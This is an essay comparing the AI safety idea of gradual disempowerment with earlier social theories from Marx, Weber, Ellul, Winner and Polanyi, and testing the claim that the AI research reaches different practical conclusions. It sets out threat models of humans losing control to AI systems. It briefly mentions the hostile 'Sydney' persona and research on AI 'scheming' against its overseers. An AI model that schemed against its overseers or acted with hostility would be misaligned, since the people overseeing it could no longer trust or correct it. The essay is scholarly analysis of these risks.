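# Does AI structural-risk research reach different practical conclusions from the social theories that came before it?

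## The mechanisms of gradual disempowerment and the older theories that describe them

Gradual disempowerment is the slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them. Firms, governments and ordinary people each hand over a little more work and judgement to AI because doing so benefits them, until people can no longer steer the institutions they live under, without anyone having planned it. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent serious harm from AI, developed the idea as an alternative to the scenario most of them had focused on, in which a very capable system seizes power quickly.

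Social theorists described much of gradual disempowerment long before modern AI. Karl Marx wrote about competition that leaves factory owners little room for kindness, and Max Weber wrote about administration by impersonal rules. Later in the twentieth century, Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner wrote about technology that people no longer direct. AI researchers might still differ from all of them over what to do, but judging whether they do requires knowing what the mechanisms are and how closely the older accounts match the new one.

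### The argument in six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set the argument out at length. Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas wrote the paper, which appeared in January 2025, with Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. That July the same six published an eleven-page version at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, under a blunter title: *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. (A position paper argues for a view and need not report experiments.)

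Kulveit and colleagues begin with large social systems, such as markets and governments, which people's actions influence and which produce outcomes that shape everyone's future. They hold that these systems are at present fairly well aligned with people. "Alignment" here means the degree to which any system, mechanical or social, satisfies what humans want, though in AI research it usually describes a machine. They argue that whatever alignment exists has causes that could go away, not that markets and states are just or that everyone gets what they want from them.

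The second claim is that institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also tend to serve people because they need people's labour, taxes, thought and obedience, a tendency called implicit alignment. In the paper's example, someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee thanks to farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, most of whom act out of self-interest and have never thought about that customer. They supply the coffee because the customer has money, which comes mainly from the customer's own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. So people are both the workers and the buyers in this loop. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the loop is easy to overlook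 because nobody has ever seen a modern economy without it.

The next claim is that people lose both kinds of influence over institutions as those institutions rely less on human labour and thought. A strike has no force against an employer who doesn't need the strikers, and a boycott has little force if the boycotters have no income. This claim assumes that AI can replace people in nearly every economic, political and cultural role. Earlier machines did not come close. The calculator took over arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argued in 2018 that AI could compete with people across almost all cognitive work, leaving displaced workers no more complex jobs to move up to. The paper illustrates a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before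 it is complete. If the model is right, good wages early on are poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

The argument about the state compares AI revenue to oil revenue. Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and the historian Charles Tilly argued that this need did much to make states more inclusive. A rentier state lives largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, and depends less on its own people. Kulveit and colleagues take this theory from Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's 1987 book *The Rentier State in the Arab World*. In such a state, untaxed citizens engage less in politics, and the government can spend its income on keeping the elite and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have much the same relationship with its citizens.

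An oil state still needs human police, soldiers and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. AI could replace them too, which makes the case for alarm stronger than the comparison with oil states suggests. But this difference also limits the comparison as evidence, because oil states can only show what happens when a state depends less on its people, not when it stops depending on them altogether.

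The fourth claim is that some systems already reward outcomes that harm people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Kulveit and colleagues develop this mostly for culture. Testing and recommendation software has already made online content more addictive. The spread of harmful ideologies has also been limited, because an ideology needs living people to carry it, and a community that it ruins tends to lose out to others. If machines can carry ideas, that limit disappears. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. They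 acknowledge that Sydney itself did little damage.

Fifth, the systems depend on one another, so problems in one spread to the others. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. Using a system that works to fix one that doesn't can also backfire. If AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income out of the proceeds, the problem moves from the economy into politics, because citizens now depend on the government for their living while the government depends on them for very little.

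Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if the economy, culture and the state all drift in this way together, people will end up unable to command meaningful resources or influence outcomes. In the milder version, they stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have no say in what happens. In the severe version, they compete with AI systems for land and energy, lose, and struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues regard this end state as an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. It is also the most speculative part of the argument. One can accept that each institution would serve people less well without accepting that the decline would continue without limit.

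People would go along with gradual disempowerment mostly because of competition. A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its economy and defence may fall behind one that hands more of both to machines. Expected automation adds to the pressure, because firms and individuals have less reason to invest in learning a skill that looks likely to be automated soon, which makes switching to AI even more attractive.

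### Structural risk and accumulative risk

Gradual disempowerment is one kind of structural risk, which is harm that arises from the incentives and institutional arrangements around AI rather than from a single accident or misuse. The term "structural risk" goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the national-security law site Lawfare. Policy analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone deliberately uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in the causal chain.

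Their historical example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and helped cause the First World War, though historians still argue about how much. The trains worked properly and nobody misused them. A newer example is the fatal Uber self-driving car crash in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

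Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer a rough test for telling structural risks from misuse and accidents. If changing the behaviour of one person, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, would leave the danger about the same, its cause is structural. Similarly, after an avalanche it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the word "structure" from social science, and their examples already included labour displacement. The categories can overlap, since the Uber crash had structural causes but was plainly also an accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that reserving the label for risks where structural causes are especially important leaves its boundaries vague.

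A year before the disempowerment paper, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller AI-driven disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irrecoverable collapse. She likens this to a frog in slowly heating water. Kulveit and colleagues cite her, but her scenario ends in a collapse, while theirs could reach its end during an economic boom.

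### How closely the older theories match

Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867. Weber's account of bureaucracy appeared after his death, in *Economy and Society* (1921–22). Ellul, a French sociologist, wrote *The Technological Society* in the 1950s. The American political theorist Langdon Winner drew on all three in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). The table compares their mechanisms, and that of the rentier-state theorists, with the 2025 versions.

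| Mechanism | In the 2025 paper | In the older theory |
|---|---|---|
| Competition punishes restraint | Firms and states that keep people in charge lose to those that do not | Marx: competition forces each capitalist's hand, whatever that person's intentions |
| Administration runs by its own rules | AI systems draft and apply rules that citizens cannot follow or question | Weber: officials apply general rules impersonally, and offices outlast their tasks |
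| Efficiency decides what survives | Cultural forms that AI can easily process and transmit crowd out others | Ellul: people keep what efficient methods can handle and drop the rest |
| Ends bend to fit means | Economic activity turns towards the needs of AI operations | Winner: people adjust their goals to the technology they have |
| States no longer need taxpayers | Governments live on AI profits | Beblawi and Luciani: governments live on oil revenue |

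Marx described a similar pressure on firms in *Capital Volume One*. His chapter on the length of the working day reviews evidence that steelmakers gave to a government inquiry into night work by boys. One after another, they said they could not stop it because of the cost. Marx also reports that manufacturers who obeyed the Factory Act of 1833 petitioned Parliament about unfair competition from those who broke it. He concludes that the outcome does not depend on anyone's good or ill will, since free competition confronts every individual capitalist with "external coercive laws". Kulveit and colleagues make very nearly the same argument about AI adoption and firms that try to keep human oversight.

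The same chapter contains an argument even closer to implicit alignment. Marx quotes an account of American slavery according to which an owner's self-interest gives a slave some protection, because a dead slave is a loss. Once a slave trade can supply a replacement at once, that protection disappears, and the owner profits most by extracting as much work as possible in the shortest time. Marx adds that for "slave-trade" we should read "labour-market". He therefore already had the idea that people are safer when they are hard to replace, but his argument does not extend to full substitution. The replacements he describes are other people, drawn from Ireland or the English countryside, so employers still need workers, however badly they treat any one of them. Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens when employers no longer need workers at all.

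Weber's theory of bureaucracy fits these mechanisms less neatly. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber lists its features as fixed areas of responsibility, a hierarchy of offices, written files, trained full-time staff and general rules in place of case-by-case commands. An office tends to carry on after it has served its purpose. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) presents this form of bureaucracy as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model for comparison with real administrations. Weber also saw bureaucracy in private business. At a conference in Vienna, he said that rational calculation was turning every worker into a small cog whose only question was how to become a bigger one (Weber, 1909, in *Max Weber on Social Bureaucratization*).

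Weber describes officials as cogs, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these officials help keep the state tied to human needs because they apply even rigid laws with discretion. They take this point from the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who studied how front-line public workers bend rules in practice. If Weber's model describes real offices well, most of this discretion disappeared long ago, and replacing clerks with AI only completes the process. If Lipsky is closer to the truth, officials still have discretion that could be lost to AI. The disempowerment argument needs Lipsky to be at least partly right, so it does more than apply Weber's theory to AI.

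Ellul used "technique" to mean efficient methods of every kind, including management and propaganda as well as machinery. *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, an essay on the philosophy of technology, quotes his stark claim that technique "has become autonomous". Winner's more careful reading is that Ellul thought technique advances only by meeting people's needs, but meets them selectively, and that over time this selection imposes a one-sided pattern on human life. Ellul's example is opinion polling, which leaves out whatever a pollster cannot express as a number, so unusual opinions disappear without anyone censoring them. (Winner once tried to tell an interviewer that he objected to private ownership of the gas company, but the form only had room for ratings of its staff and service.) Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar filter once AI systems produce and circulate most culture.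 People still have a role in both accounts. Winner insists that the car has a driver, and that the trouble lies in the relationship between the two.

Winner's own contribution is reverse adaptation, which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". A wish to get around becomes a wish to own a car, and a wish to talk to someone becomes a need to maintain a national telephone system. People come to judge reading and leisure by speed and efficiency, which are sensible standards for a production line. In a passage reproduced in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, Winner proposes asking what governs a technological society as well as who governs it, since some constraints may hold regardless of who is in power.

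Reverse adaptation, in which people's wants change until the available technology can satisfy them, resembles the 2025 argument but is nearly its opposite in one respect. Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe people whose wants stay the same while the economy stops responding to them. The difference matters because they define alignment as the satisfaction of what humans want, and by that definition a thoroughly reverse-adapted population would count as well served. They concede in a footnote that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and reply that one can still study how cultural patterns affect human welfare. That is reasonable, but it introduces welfare as a second standard, which they do not define.

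### What the 2025 paper cites

Of the five matches, rentier-state theory is the only one that Kulveit and colleagues draw from its original source. They also cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens for their opening claim that people and social systems shape each other, Lipsky for officials' discretion, Tilly and Margaret Levi for the state's reliance on its citizens, and Marshall McLuhan for the effect of printing on culture. Their related-work section covers economics, history, sociology, philosophy and AI research, but it does not discuss Marx, Weber, Ellul or Winner, and none of the four appears in the reference list of the January version. The 2019 article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe does not discuss them either.

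"Gradual Disempowerment" reaches Marx's mechanism through more recent work, including a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe in a journal of science and technology studies. Dafoe argued that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even though each person or state remains free, for a time, to make uncompetitive choices. The paper also quotes MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory".

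Science and technology studies is the academic field that examines how scientific knowledge and technologies develop and how they affect society. Its researchers generally hold that technology and society shape each other, and so reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops independently of society and largely determines social change.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh use sociology only superficially and remain, in essence, technological determinists. The criticism of their sociology is fair as far as the four classic authors go. The charge of determinism is harder to defend in its strong form, because Kulveit and colleagues attribute the problem to the incentives of people and institutions and say explicitly that intervention is still possible. Jedlička's objection that the feedback loops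 in both scenarios only ever make things worse is stronger. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer "not necessarily" because pressure in one system spills into the others, and they spend far longer on this spillover than on how people might respond.

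## What the defence claims and what counts as a different conclusion

AI researchers who write about gradual disempowerment have mostly not discussed Marx, Weber, Ellul or Winner, so critics can complain that they are rediscovering old ideas. One reply, the different-conclusions defence, is that restating known mechanisms is acceptable if it leads to different practical conclusions. The strength of this reply depends on how different the conclusions are and why they differ.

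### The complaint that none of this is new

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) describes eight ways people could permanently lose influence even if engineers knew how to build AI systems that shut down when asked. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers use, and four of the disempowerment paper's six co-authors had mentored the project.

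A commenter, Davidmanheim, objected that "disempowerment" implies losing control that people now have, and that nobody had defined this control. For example, a majority of citizens in a democracy can't reliably make a particular company switch off a data centre, because laws and procedures stand in the way, and Davidmanheim thought even a supermajority probably couldn't. Critics could therefore reasonably say that "this isn't a new thing". Companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold much of the power, for reasons that so far have little to do with AI.

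The data-centre example is weaker than it looks. Constitutional protections exist partly to stop majorities from closing a company on a whim, so a majority that fails to do so hasn't necessarily lost anything. The broader point is harder to dismiss. It also differs a little from the complaint about Marx and Weber, because Davidmanheim was saying that the loss of control is old, not that the explanation of it is old. (An old problem usually has an old literature, but someone could still explain it in a new way.)

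David Krueger, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that AI had mattered over the previous couple of years, and he thought it had mattered for longer if one counts other technologies that model people and help turn money into influence. He said gradual disempowerment can be seen as a continuation of historical trends or as a break with them. He leaned towards continuation, but said his co-author David Duvenaud would stress how things change once humans become redundant.

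This disagreement matters for the defence. If Duvenaud is right, AI researchers start from an assumption that Marx and Weber never made, so different recommendations would be unsurprising. If Krueger is right, they start from roughly the same assumptions as the older writers, and any difference in their recommendations needs another explanation.

In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that offers career advice and publishes interviews about AI risk, Duvenaud himself granted that the forces behind disempowerment are in a sense business as usual. He said people's control over states is already very weak in many ways. He also gave the example of clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and producers know what they are making, but anyone who makes something longer and more educational gets fewer views. He expects AI to strengthen forces like these and remove some of the safeguards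 against them, above all states' need for their citizens.

Other academics have complained about the AI safety field's reading habits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers who "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. That complaint concerned technical work on the insides of AI models, so it is only indirect evidence of how the field treats social theory. *Sociology and the Politics of AI* (2026), a commentary in a sociology journal, is more directly relevant. It traces sociological work on AI back to the mid-1980s, when scholars were already writing about automated judgement and how responsibility divides between people and machines. These sociologists wrote about AI itself, so an AI researcher can't excuse skipping them on the ground that they knew nothing about computers, as one might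 with Weber.

### The defence, premise by premise

Nobody seems to have published a full defence of the claim that AI structural-risk research reaches different practical conclusions from earlier social theories. The version below is a reconstruction from passing remarks by AI researchers.

1. Restating known mechanisms is acceptable if the restatement leads to different practical conclusions.
2. The older theories ended in critique or fatalism.
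3. AI research on gradual disempowerment ends in technical interventions, monitoring and urgent action.
4. So the restatement is acceptable.

The closest published claim is a remark by Kulveit and colleagues that gradual disempowerment merits "substantially different technical research and policy interventions". But they were comparing it with other AI scenarios, such as a sudden seizure of power by a machine. They wanted to persuade AI safety researchers that a neglected risk needed its own research, so they had no need to mention Ellul. The remark gives some support to premise 3 but none to premise 2.

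Duvenaud came closer to comparing his own field with others. In excerpts from the interview posted online by its host, Robert Wiblin, he said the experts who ought to be working on the problem don't take seriously the possibility of machines that compete with humans in every domain. Most economists, he said, build models in which machines complement human labour, and treat anything beyond that as unimaginable. He also thought people were neglecting the use of large language models to help design institutions, and the question of how institutional design affects whether things go well at all, since most people treat it as a search for marginal improvements. He was claiming to reach different conclusions, but he criticised present-day economists for lacking imagination and didn't accuse the older social theorists of fatalism.

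He also called his analysis amateur and said he hoped it would bait sociologists and historians into doing a better job. This is a separate justification, under which a restatement is worthwhile if it attracts people who know more, whatever it concludes. It is a decent reason to discuss the analysis on a podcast, but it fits poorly with the defence that the analysis reaches different conclusions. If experts need to redo the analysis, the recommendations based on it are provisional too.

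The phrase "critique or fatalism" in premise 2 also covers two different positions. A fatalist holds that no available action would change the outcome, so anyone who proposes an intervention disagrees with the fatalist. A critic may hold only that something is wrong, and leave the remedy to others. Proposing an intervention doesn't contradict that critic, who might have been hoping for one. If the older writers were mostly critics, AI researchers would be continuing their work, which is worthwhile but gives them more reason to cite it. What the older writers recommended is a historical question, and so is whether AI research has produced the interventions, measurements and well-founded urgency claimed for it in premise 3.

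### Five parts of a practical conclusion

A practical conclusion has five parts: what to do, who should do it, what instrument they should use, how soon they should act, and how likely they are to succeed. Two theories can agree on some of these parts and differ on others, and a reader who asks only which theory is more practical can easily miss this.

Winner wrote about the tomato harvester, which had political effects because it worked well. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick summarises Winner's view as two early decisions: whether to pursue a technology at all, and how to design and arrange it. The best time to make them is before the technology is widely used and people have invested heavily in it. Duvenaud also wants early action, in the form of better forecasting, governance and coordination before people lose real power. He told 80,000 Hours that people now have a lot of influence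 but coordinate badly. He expects coordination to improve as human influence shrinks, but fears that people will lose their influence before they coordinate well.

Winner and Duvenaud both want early action, for different reasons. They differ more on what to do, since Winner's first decision includes the option of not building the technology, while Duvenaud emphasises institutions that could cope with it.

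Differences are easiest to find in research tools, but a new tool for predicting social change doesn't amount to a new view about what to do with the prediction. For example, Duvenaud is working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, and a few others to train a language model only on text written up to about 1930 and see how well it predicts the headlines of 1940. If they find a way of questioning the model that works, they can use it on a model with data up to 2025 to ask about 2035. Ellul could not have proposed this, but any two theories written fifty years apart will differ in their tools. If a new tool were enough to count as a different conclusion, almost any repetition of an earlier theory could be defended in the same way.

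A better standard is whether the difference would change what somebody does, and not only how they describe it. For example, the difference counts if the AI research gives a legislator who already accepts the older conclusion good reason to vote for a different law, or to act this year when she had planned to wait.

Hope is unlike the other parts, because someone who thinks that nothing will help has no use for a deadline or an instrument. Gaining some hope where there was none therefore changes everything else, but a slight increase after that may change nothing. AI researchers are not obviously more hopeful than the earlier theorists. In an interview, Duvenaud put the chance of losing almost everything he values by 2100 at 70 to 80%. He also predicted that politicians would promise to protect people's jobs without having any workable way to slow automation. He isn't a fatalist, since he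 is proposing and doing research that he thinks could help. But a hostile reader could pick quotations from that interview that make him sound fairly resigned, which is a reason for caution about similar quotations from Ellul.

### Where a difference comes from

Premise 1 sounds reasonable until one tries it on cases. Suppose a doctor examines a patient, finds a disease that a colleague found years ago, and prescribes a different drug. If the drug is better and only reached the market last year, the patient has every reason to be glad of the second visit, even though the diagnosis was a repeat. (The doctor could have saved an hour by reading the file.)

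Suppose an engineer designs a kind of bridge that other engineers gave up on after one fell down, and she never read about the collapse. Her conclusion differs from theirs, but that doesn't excuse her for not having read about it. So premise 1 is false as it stands.

The doctor had new evidence from trials of the new drug. She could also have had a new premise, for example that the patient was about to move somewhere the old drug was unavailable. The engineer had neither, and didn't know about the earlier collapse. Her bridge might still stand by luck, perhaps because steel has improved so much since then. But in that case the better steel justifies the design, and she would need to know about the collapse to see why the steel matters.

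Some AI researchers do have worries of the engineer's kind. Transformer describes a paper in which researchers worry that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it, will repeat the mistakes of ape-language research fifty years ago. Confirmation bias and insularity damaged that field, although its researchers meant well.

Premise 1 therefore needs an amendment that allows researchers to restate known mechanisms if new evidence or new premises lead them to different practical conclusions. A rough check is to imagine the researchers reading the older work carefully. If they would keep their recommendation and could explain why the older writer's reasons don't apply, the difference doesn't come from not knowing the older work.

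Full substitution, the premise that AI can replace people in nearly every role, is the obvious candidate for a new premise. It matters much more to some recommendations than to others. If strikes will lose their force once employers don't need workers, people have a reason to secure protections while strikes still work. But a rule requiring companies to publish more about their products could make sense with or without full substitution. So one has to check separately whether each part of a conclusion depends on that premise. The conclusions also rest on several premises, and they are no more certain than those premises. Duvenaud says that even if machines outcompete people at everything, he has no decisive argument that humans couldn't go on collecting a small share of the wealth forever.

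Ignorance can also affect how researchers use historical examples. Duvenaud uses the English monarchy to argue that owning everything is a weaker protection than it sounds, and asks how kings with absolute power became figureheads. Historians have a fairly full answer, which includes a civil war, the execution of Charles I in 1649 and the overthrow of James II in 1688. Duvenaud's point about ownership may well still hold, but the practical lesson could change. Better monitoring would have done little for a king who had already lost the war, though it might help someone who is losing power too gradually to notice.

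### Credit and wasted work

People who complain that AI structural-risk research repeats earlier social theories may mean that the researchers failed to credit earlier writers, or that they wasted their time. The defence that the research reaches different practical conclusions answers only the complaint about wasted time. Researchers who propose a better response to a problem still can't claim an earlier writer's analysis of it as their own discovery.

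Crediting earlier thinkers is partly a matter of fairness, but it also helps readers. A reader who learns that Marx made an argument can look up what his critics said about it and what happened when governments acted on it. Duvenaud is disarming when he admits that he is an amateur, but the admission doesn't help readers find those sources. His paper directs them to work on the theory of rentier states, but not to the four classic authors.

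A paper can also cite all the relevant earlier work and still waste its readers' time. But even if the different-conclusions defence fails, the work might have been worth doing, because a restatement can be useful without concluding anything new. By publishing at a machine-learning conference, Kulveit and colleagues brought the argument to people who build AI systems, few of whom are likely to read Weber. Repetition can also serve as confirmation when people reach the same conclusion independently. The work here was not entirely independent, because part of the argument came through Dafoe's article in a journal of science and technology studies, a field whose researchers know the older theories well.

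AI safety researchers often give speed as their reason for bypassing academic habits. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing. Both were explaining why researchers skip journals and conferences, but researchers could easily use the same reasoning to skip old sociology.

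Urgency is a circular excuse for not looking at earlier work. It is one of the conclusions that supposedly set AI research apart from the older theories. Earlier writers also made urgent predictions about machines, and how those predictions turned out is evidence about how much urgency is justified now. A researcher who is too hurried to look at that evidence is relying on a conclusion that the evidence might overturn.

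## Whether the older social theorists were fatalists

Defending AI structural-risk research on the grounds that it reaches different practical conclusions means assuming that the older social theories ended in critique or fatalism. Readers often call anyone who writes gloomily about machines a fatalist, even though these writers hold quite different views.

Suppose an engineer has seen cracks in a dam and is certain it will burst in spring. She is a determinist about the dam, because she thinks earlier causes have already settled what it will do, but she can still advise the villagers below to move uphill. If she expects them to ignore her, she is also a pessimist. If she describes the cracks but doesn't advise anyone to do anything, she is a critic without a programme. She is a fatalist about the villagers only if she thinks they will drown whatever they do.

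Anyone who calls a writer a fatalist has to say which outcome the writer thought people couldn't prevent. An engineer who has given up on saving a dam may still try to save the people below it. Weber gave up on getting rid of bureaucracy, and Ellul gave up on politics for a time. Whether either was a fatalist depends on what else he thought people could save.

Technological determinism is a narrower view than technological pessimism. Someone who believed the naive version of determinism that Winner describes in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* would find it hard to recommend anything, because it gives people's decisions no part in shaping technology or its effects. Wauzzinski's *Technological Pessimism* applies the label "pessimist" to writers whose overall assessment of technology is negative, with Ellul as the main example. A pessimist in this sense can think that technology has done great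 harm and still recommend many ways to respond.

### Marx and Polanyi

Marx's recommendations follow from his claim that competition compels factory owners to act as they do. If it does, appealing to an owner's conscience will achieve little, and a remedy has to either bind all the competitors at once or end the competition. Marx wanted restrictions on all owners in the short term, though he eventually wanted to abolish the competition between them.

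In *Capital*, Marx follows the long fight over English factory legislation, and he ends his chapter on the working day by urging workers to unite as a class and force through a legal limit on their hours. He thought such laws worked, reporting that after the textile mills were made to shorten the working day, they grew remarkably between 1853 and 1860 while their workers' condition visibly improved. The *Communist Manifesto* (1848), which he wrote with Friedrich Engels, also lists ten measures for a workers' government to take on the way to common ownership, including a graduated income tax and free schooling.

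The economist David Ricardo shared part of Marx's diagnosis but recommended almost nothing. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era*, finds that both men thought capitalism would keep displacing workers with machines. Ricardo saw no alternative to capitalism, so he could only hope that something else would create jobs, such as a war or employers spending their profits on servants. Marx thought workers could replace the system. On Liu's reading, Marx also doubted that machines would cause very high unemployment under capitalism, because displaced workers become so cheap to hire that employers have less reason to buy machines. His programme was therefore meant for workers whom employers exploit but still need.

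The case for calling Marx a fatalist rests on his talk of inevitability. The *Manifesto* declares that the fall of the capitalist class and the victory of the workers are equally inevitable. But in the preface to *Capital*, he writes that although a society can't skip the stages of its development or abolish them by law, it can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs". He was a determinist about the outcome, but he thought people could affect how soon it came and how many suffered before then.

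In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi argued that a market economy treats labour, land and money as goods for sale, although nobody produces them for that purpose. Labour is people's lives, he argued, and a society that let the price of labour alone decide how people lived would ruin them. Nineteenth-century societies protected themselves with factory laws, trade unions, social insurance and tariffs, an organised resistance to the market that Polanyi called a countermovement. He wanted to complete it by having public institutions and unions, rather than the market, set basic wages, hours and working conditions.

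Polanyi also argued that slowing a change can be worthwhile even if it can't be stopped. In Tudor England, landlords fenced off common fields for sheep, and the Crown passed laws against it for over a century without ending the practice. Later historians took this as proof that the laws were futile, but Polanyi replied that they had slowed the change enough for displaced farmworkers to find other work. He argued that governments often can't choose the direction of a change but may be able to choose its rate. His reply assumes that displaced people can find other work, which they couldn't under the premise of full substitution.

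He thought that protective measures had also disrupted the market economy they were protecting people from, and that the resulting breakdown helped fascism to power. But even with these terrible side effects, the measures changed the outcome.

### Weber

Weber's reputation as a fatalist owes most to a passage near the end of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05). He writes that the modern economic order determines the lives of everyone born into it, and may continue to do so until the last ton of fossil fuel has burnt. Talcott Parsons's 1930 English translation called this order an "iron cage". Weber also ranked a fully established bureaucracy among the hardest social structures to destroy, and argued that a revolution merely puts new people in charge of it. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he told students to expect a polar night of icy darkness.

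The sociologist Alvin Gouldner complained in 1955 that theorists of bureaucracy, many of them working from Weber, kept insisting that bureaucracy was inevitable when they could have been explaining how to mitigate it. This may be a fair description of Weber's followers, but Weber himself had asked how to mitigate it. In his 1909 Vienna speech about workers turning into small cogs, he said the great question was what people could set against the machinery to keep part of humanity free from it.

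Weber gave a detailed answer in newspaper articles of 1917, which he expanded into *Parliament and Government in a Reconstructed Germany* (1918). It depends on a distinction between officials and politicians. A good official carries out an order he disagrees with as conscientiously as if he believed in it. A politician who did the same would be failing at his job, which is to fight for a cause in public and resign if he can't pursue it. He thought imperial Germany had let officials make political decisions, and that their training had left them unfit to take responsibility for the results.

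Officials could resist control because they had expert knowledge and could keep official information secret. Weber therefore wanted parliamentary committees that could question experts under oath with the responsible officials present. He wanted a minority of members to be able to start an inquiry, since a governing majority might not want one. Committee work would also train politicians who understood administration well enough to direct it. He called for the repeal of a constitutional clause that made party leaders give up their seats in parliament if they joined the federal council, where the states' governments sat. After the war he pressed for a president chosen by popular vote.

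Weber concerned himself with a clause about the federal council, which a fatalist would not have done. Germany also adopted some of what he wanted. The Weimar constitution of 1919 let a fifth of the members of parliament demand an inquiry, and it created a directly elected president. The presidency turned out badly. President Hindenburg used its emergency powers to govern without a parliamentary majority, and in 1933 he appointed Hitler chancellor. The historian Wolfgang Mommsen later criticised Weber's faith in strong leaders at length. The criticism is serious, but it concerns a remedy that Weber proposed, so it does not show that he was a fatalist.

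Scholars have also questioned the translation "iron cage". The sociologist Peter Baehr pointed out in 2001 that Weber's German means something closer to a shell as hard as steel. The new translation isn't obviously more hopeful, because a shell may have become part of the creature inside, whereas a caged creature would be the same outside its cage. The rest of the passage is stronger evidence that Weber wasn't a complete fatalist, since he adds that nobody knows who will live in this shell in future, or whether new prophets will arise. He was a fatalist about the survival of bureaucracy, but he thought people could still decide who controlled it.

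### Ellul

Ellul is the hardest of these writers to defend against the charge of fatalism. In *The Technological Society* he maintains that an individual's acts and ideas currently have no influence on social, political or economic mechanisms. He also dismisses collective action. Elwell's chapter *The Technological System* (2026) explains that Ellul took the labour movement as his model for all social movements. It began with the hope of ending the economy's hold over human life, and ended up bargaining over production and consumption. Ellul thought pacifism, communism and environmentalism worked in the same way, as safety valves that let people express their revolt and then fitted them back into the system. He thought even radical books did the system no harm, because readers flit from one to another.

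Many reviewers concluded that Ellul had left people no way out. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, an essay on the book's reception, quotes several of them. The historian Christopher Lasch wrote in 1970 of Ellul's "technological determinism" and his bleak pessimism. A reviewer in 1971 found something absurd in how tirelessly Ellul insisted there was no hope of escape.

Ellul had already denied the charge in the foreword to the 1964 English edition. He compared himself to a doctor in an epidemic, who has to diagnose the disease while exposed to it, and said he did not mean to show that people are determined. He wrote that his forecasts were only probable, and that he had assumed people would fail to pull themselves together and no other decisive event would intervene.

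A conditional forecast of this kind is formally incompatible with fatalism. But it does little to answer the charge of fatalism if the condition cannot be met, and the book rules out most of the obvious ways people could pull themselves together.

One reply from Ellul's defenders is that he exaggerated on purpose. Katherine Temple argued in 1980 that he described society as already machine-like only to show where it was probably heading if nothing changed. The book's foreword offers some support for this. But The New Atlantis concedes that readers often can't tell whether Ellul is describing society or extrapolating from it, and suggests that this may be the book's worst fault. If Temple is right, Ellul was not a fatalist, but his descriptions are less reliable as evidence about the society he lived in.

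Another reply is that *The Technological Society* is only half of Ellul's argument. He was a lay theologian as well as a sociologist, and he meant his books of social analysis to stand in tension with his religious ones, such as *The Ethics of Freedom*, which are about responsibility and hope. He complained in 1981 that nobody was reading them together. This is good evidence about what Ellul himself believed, but it is less useful to a secular legislator, since on this reading the escape from technique comes through Christian faith.

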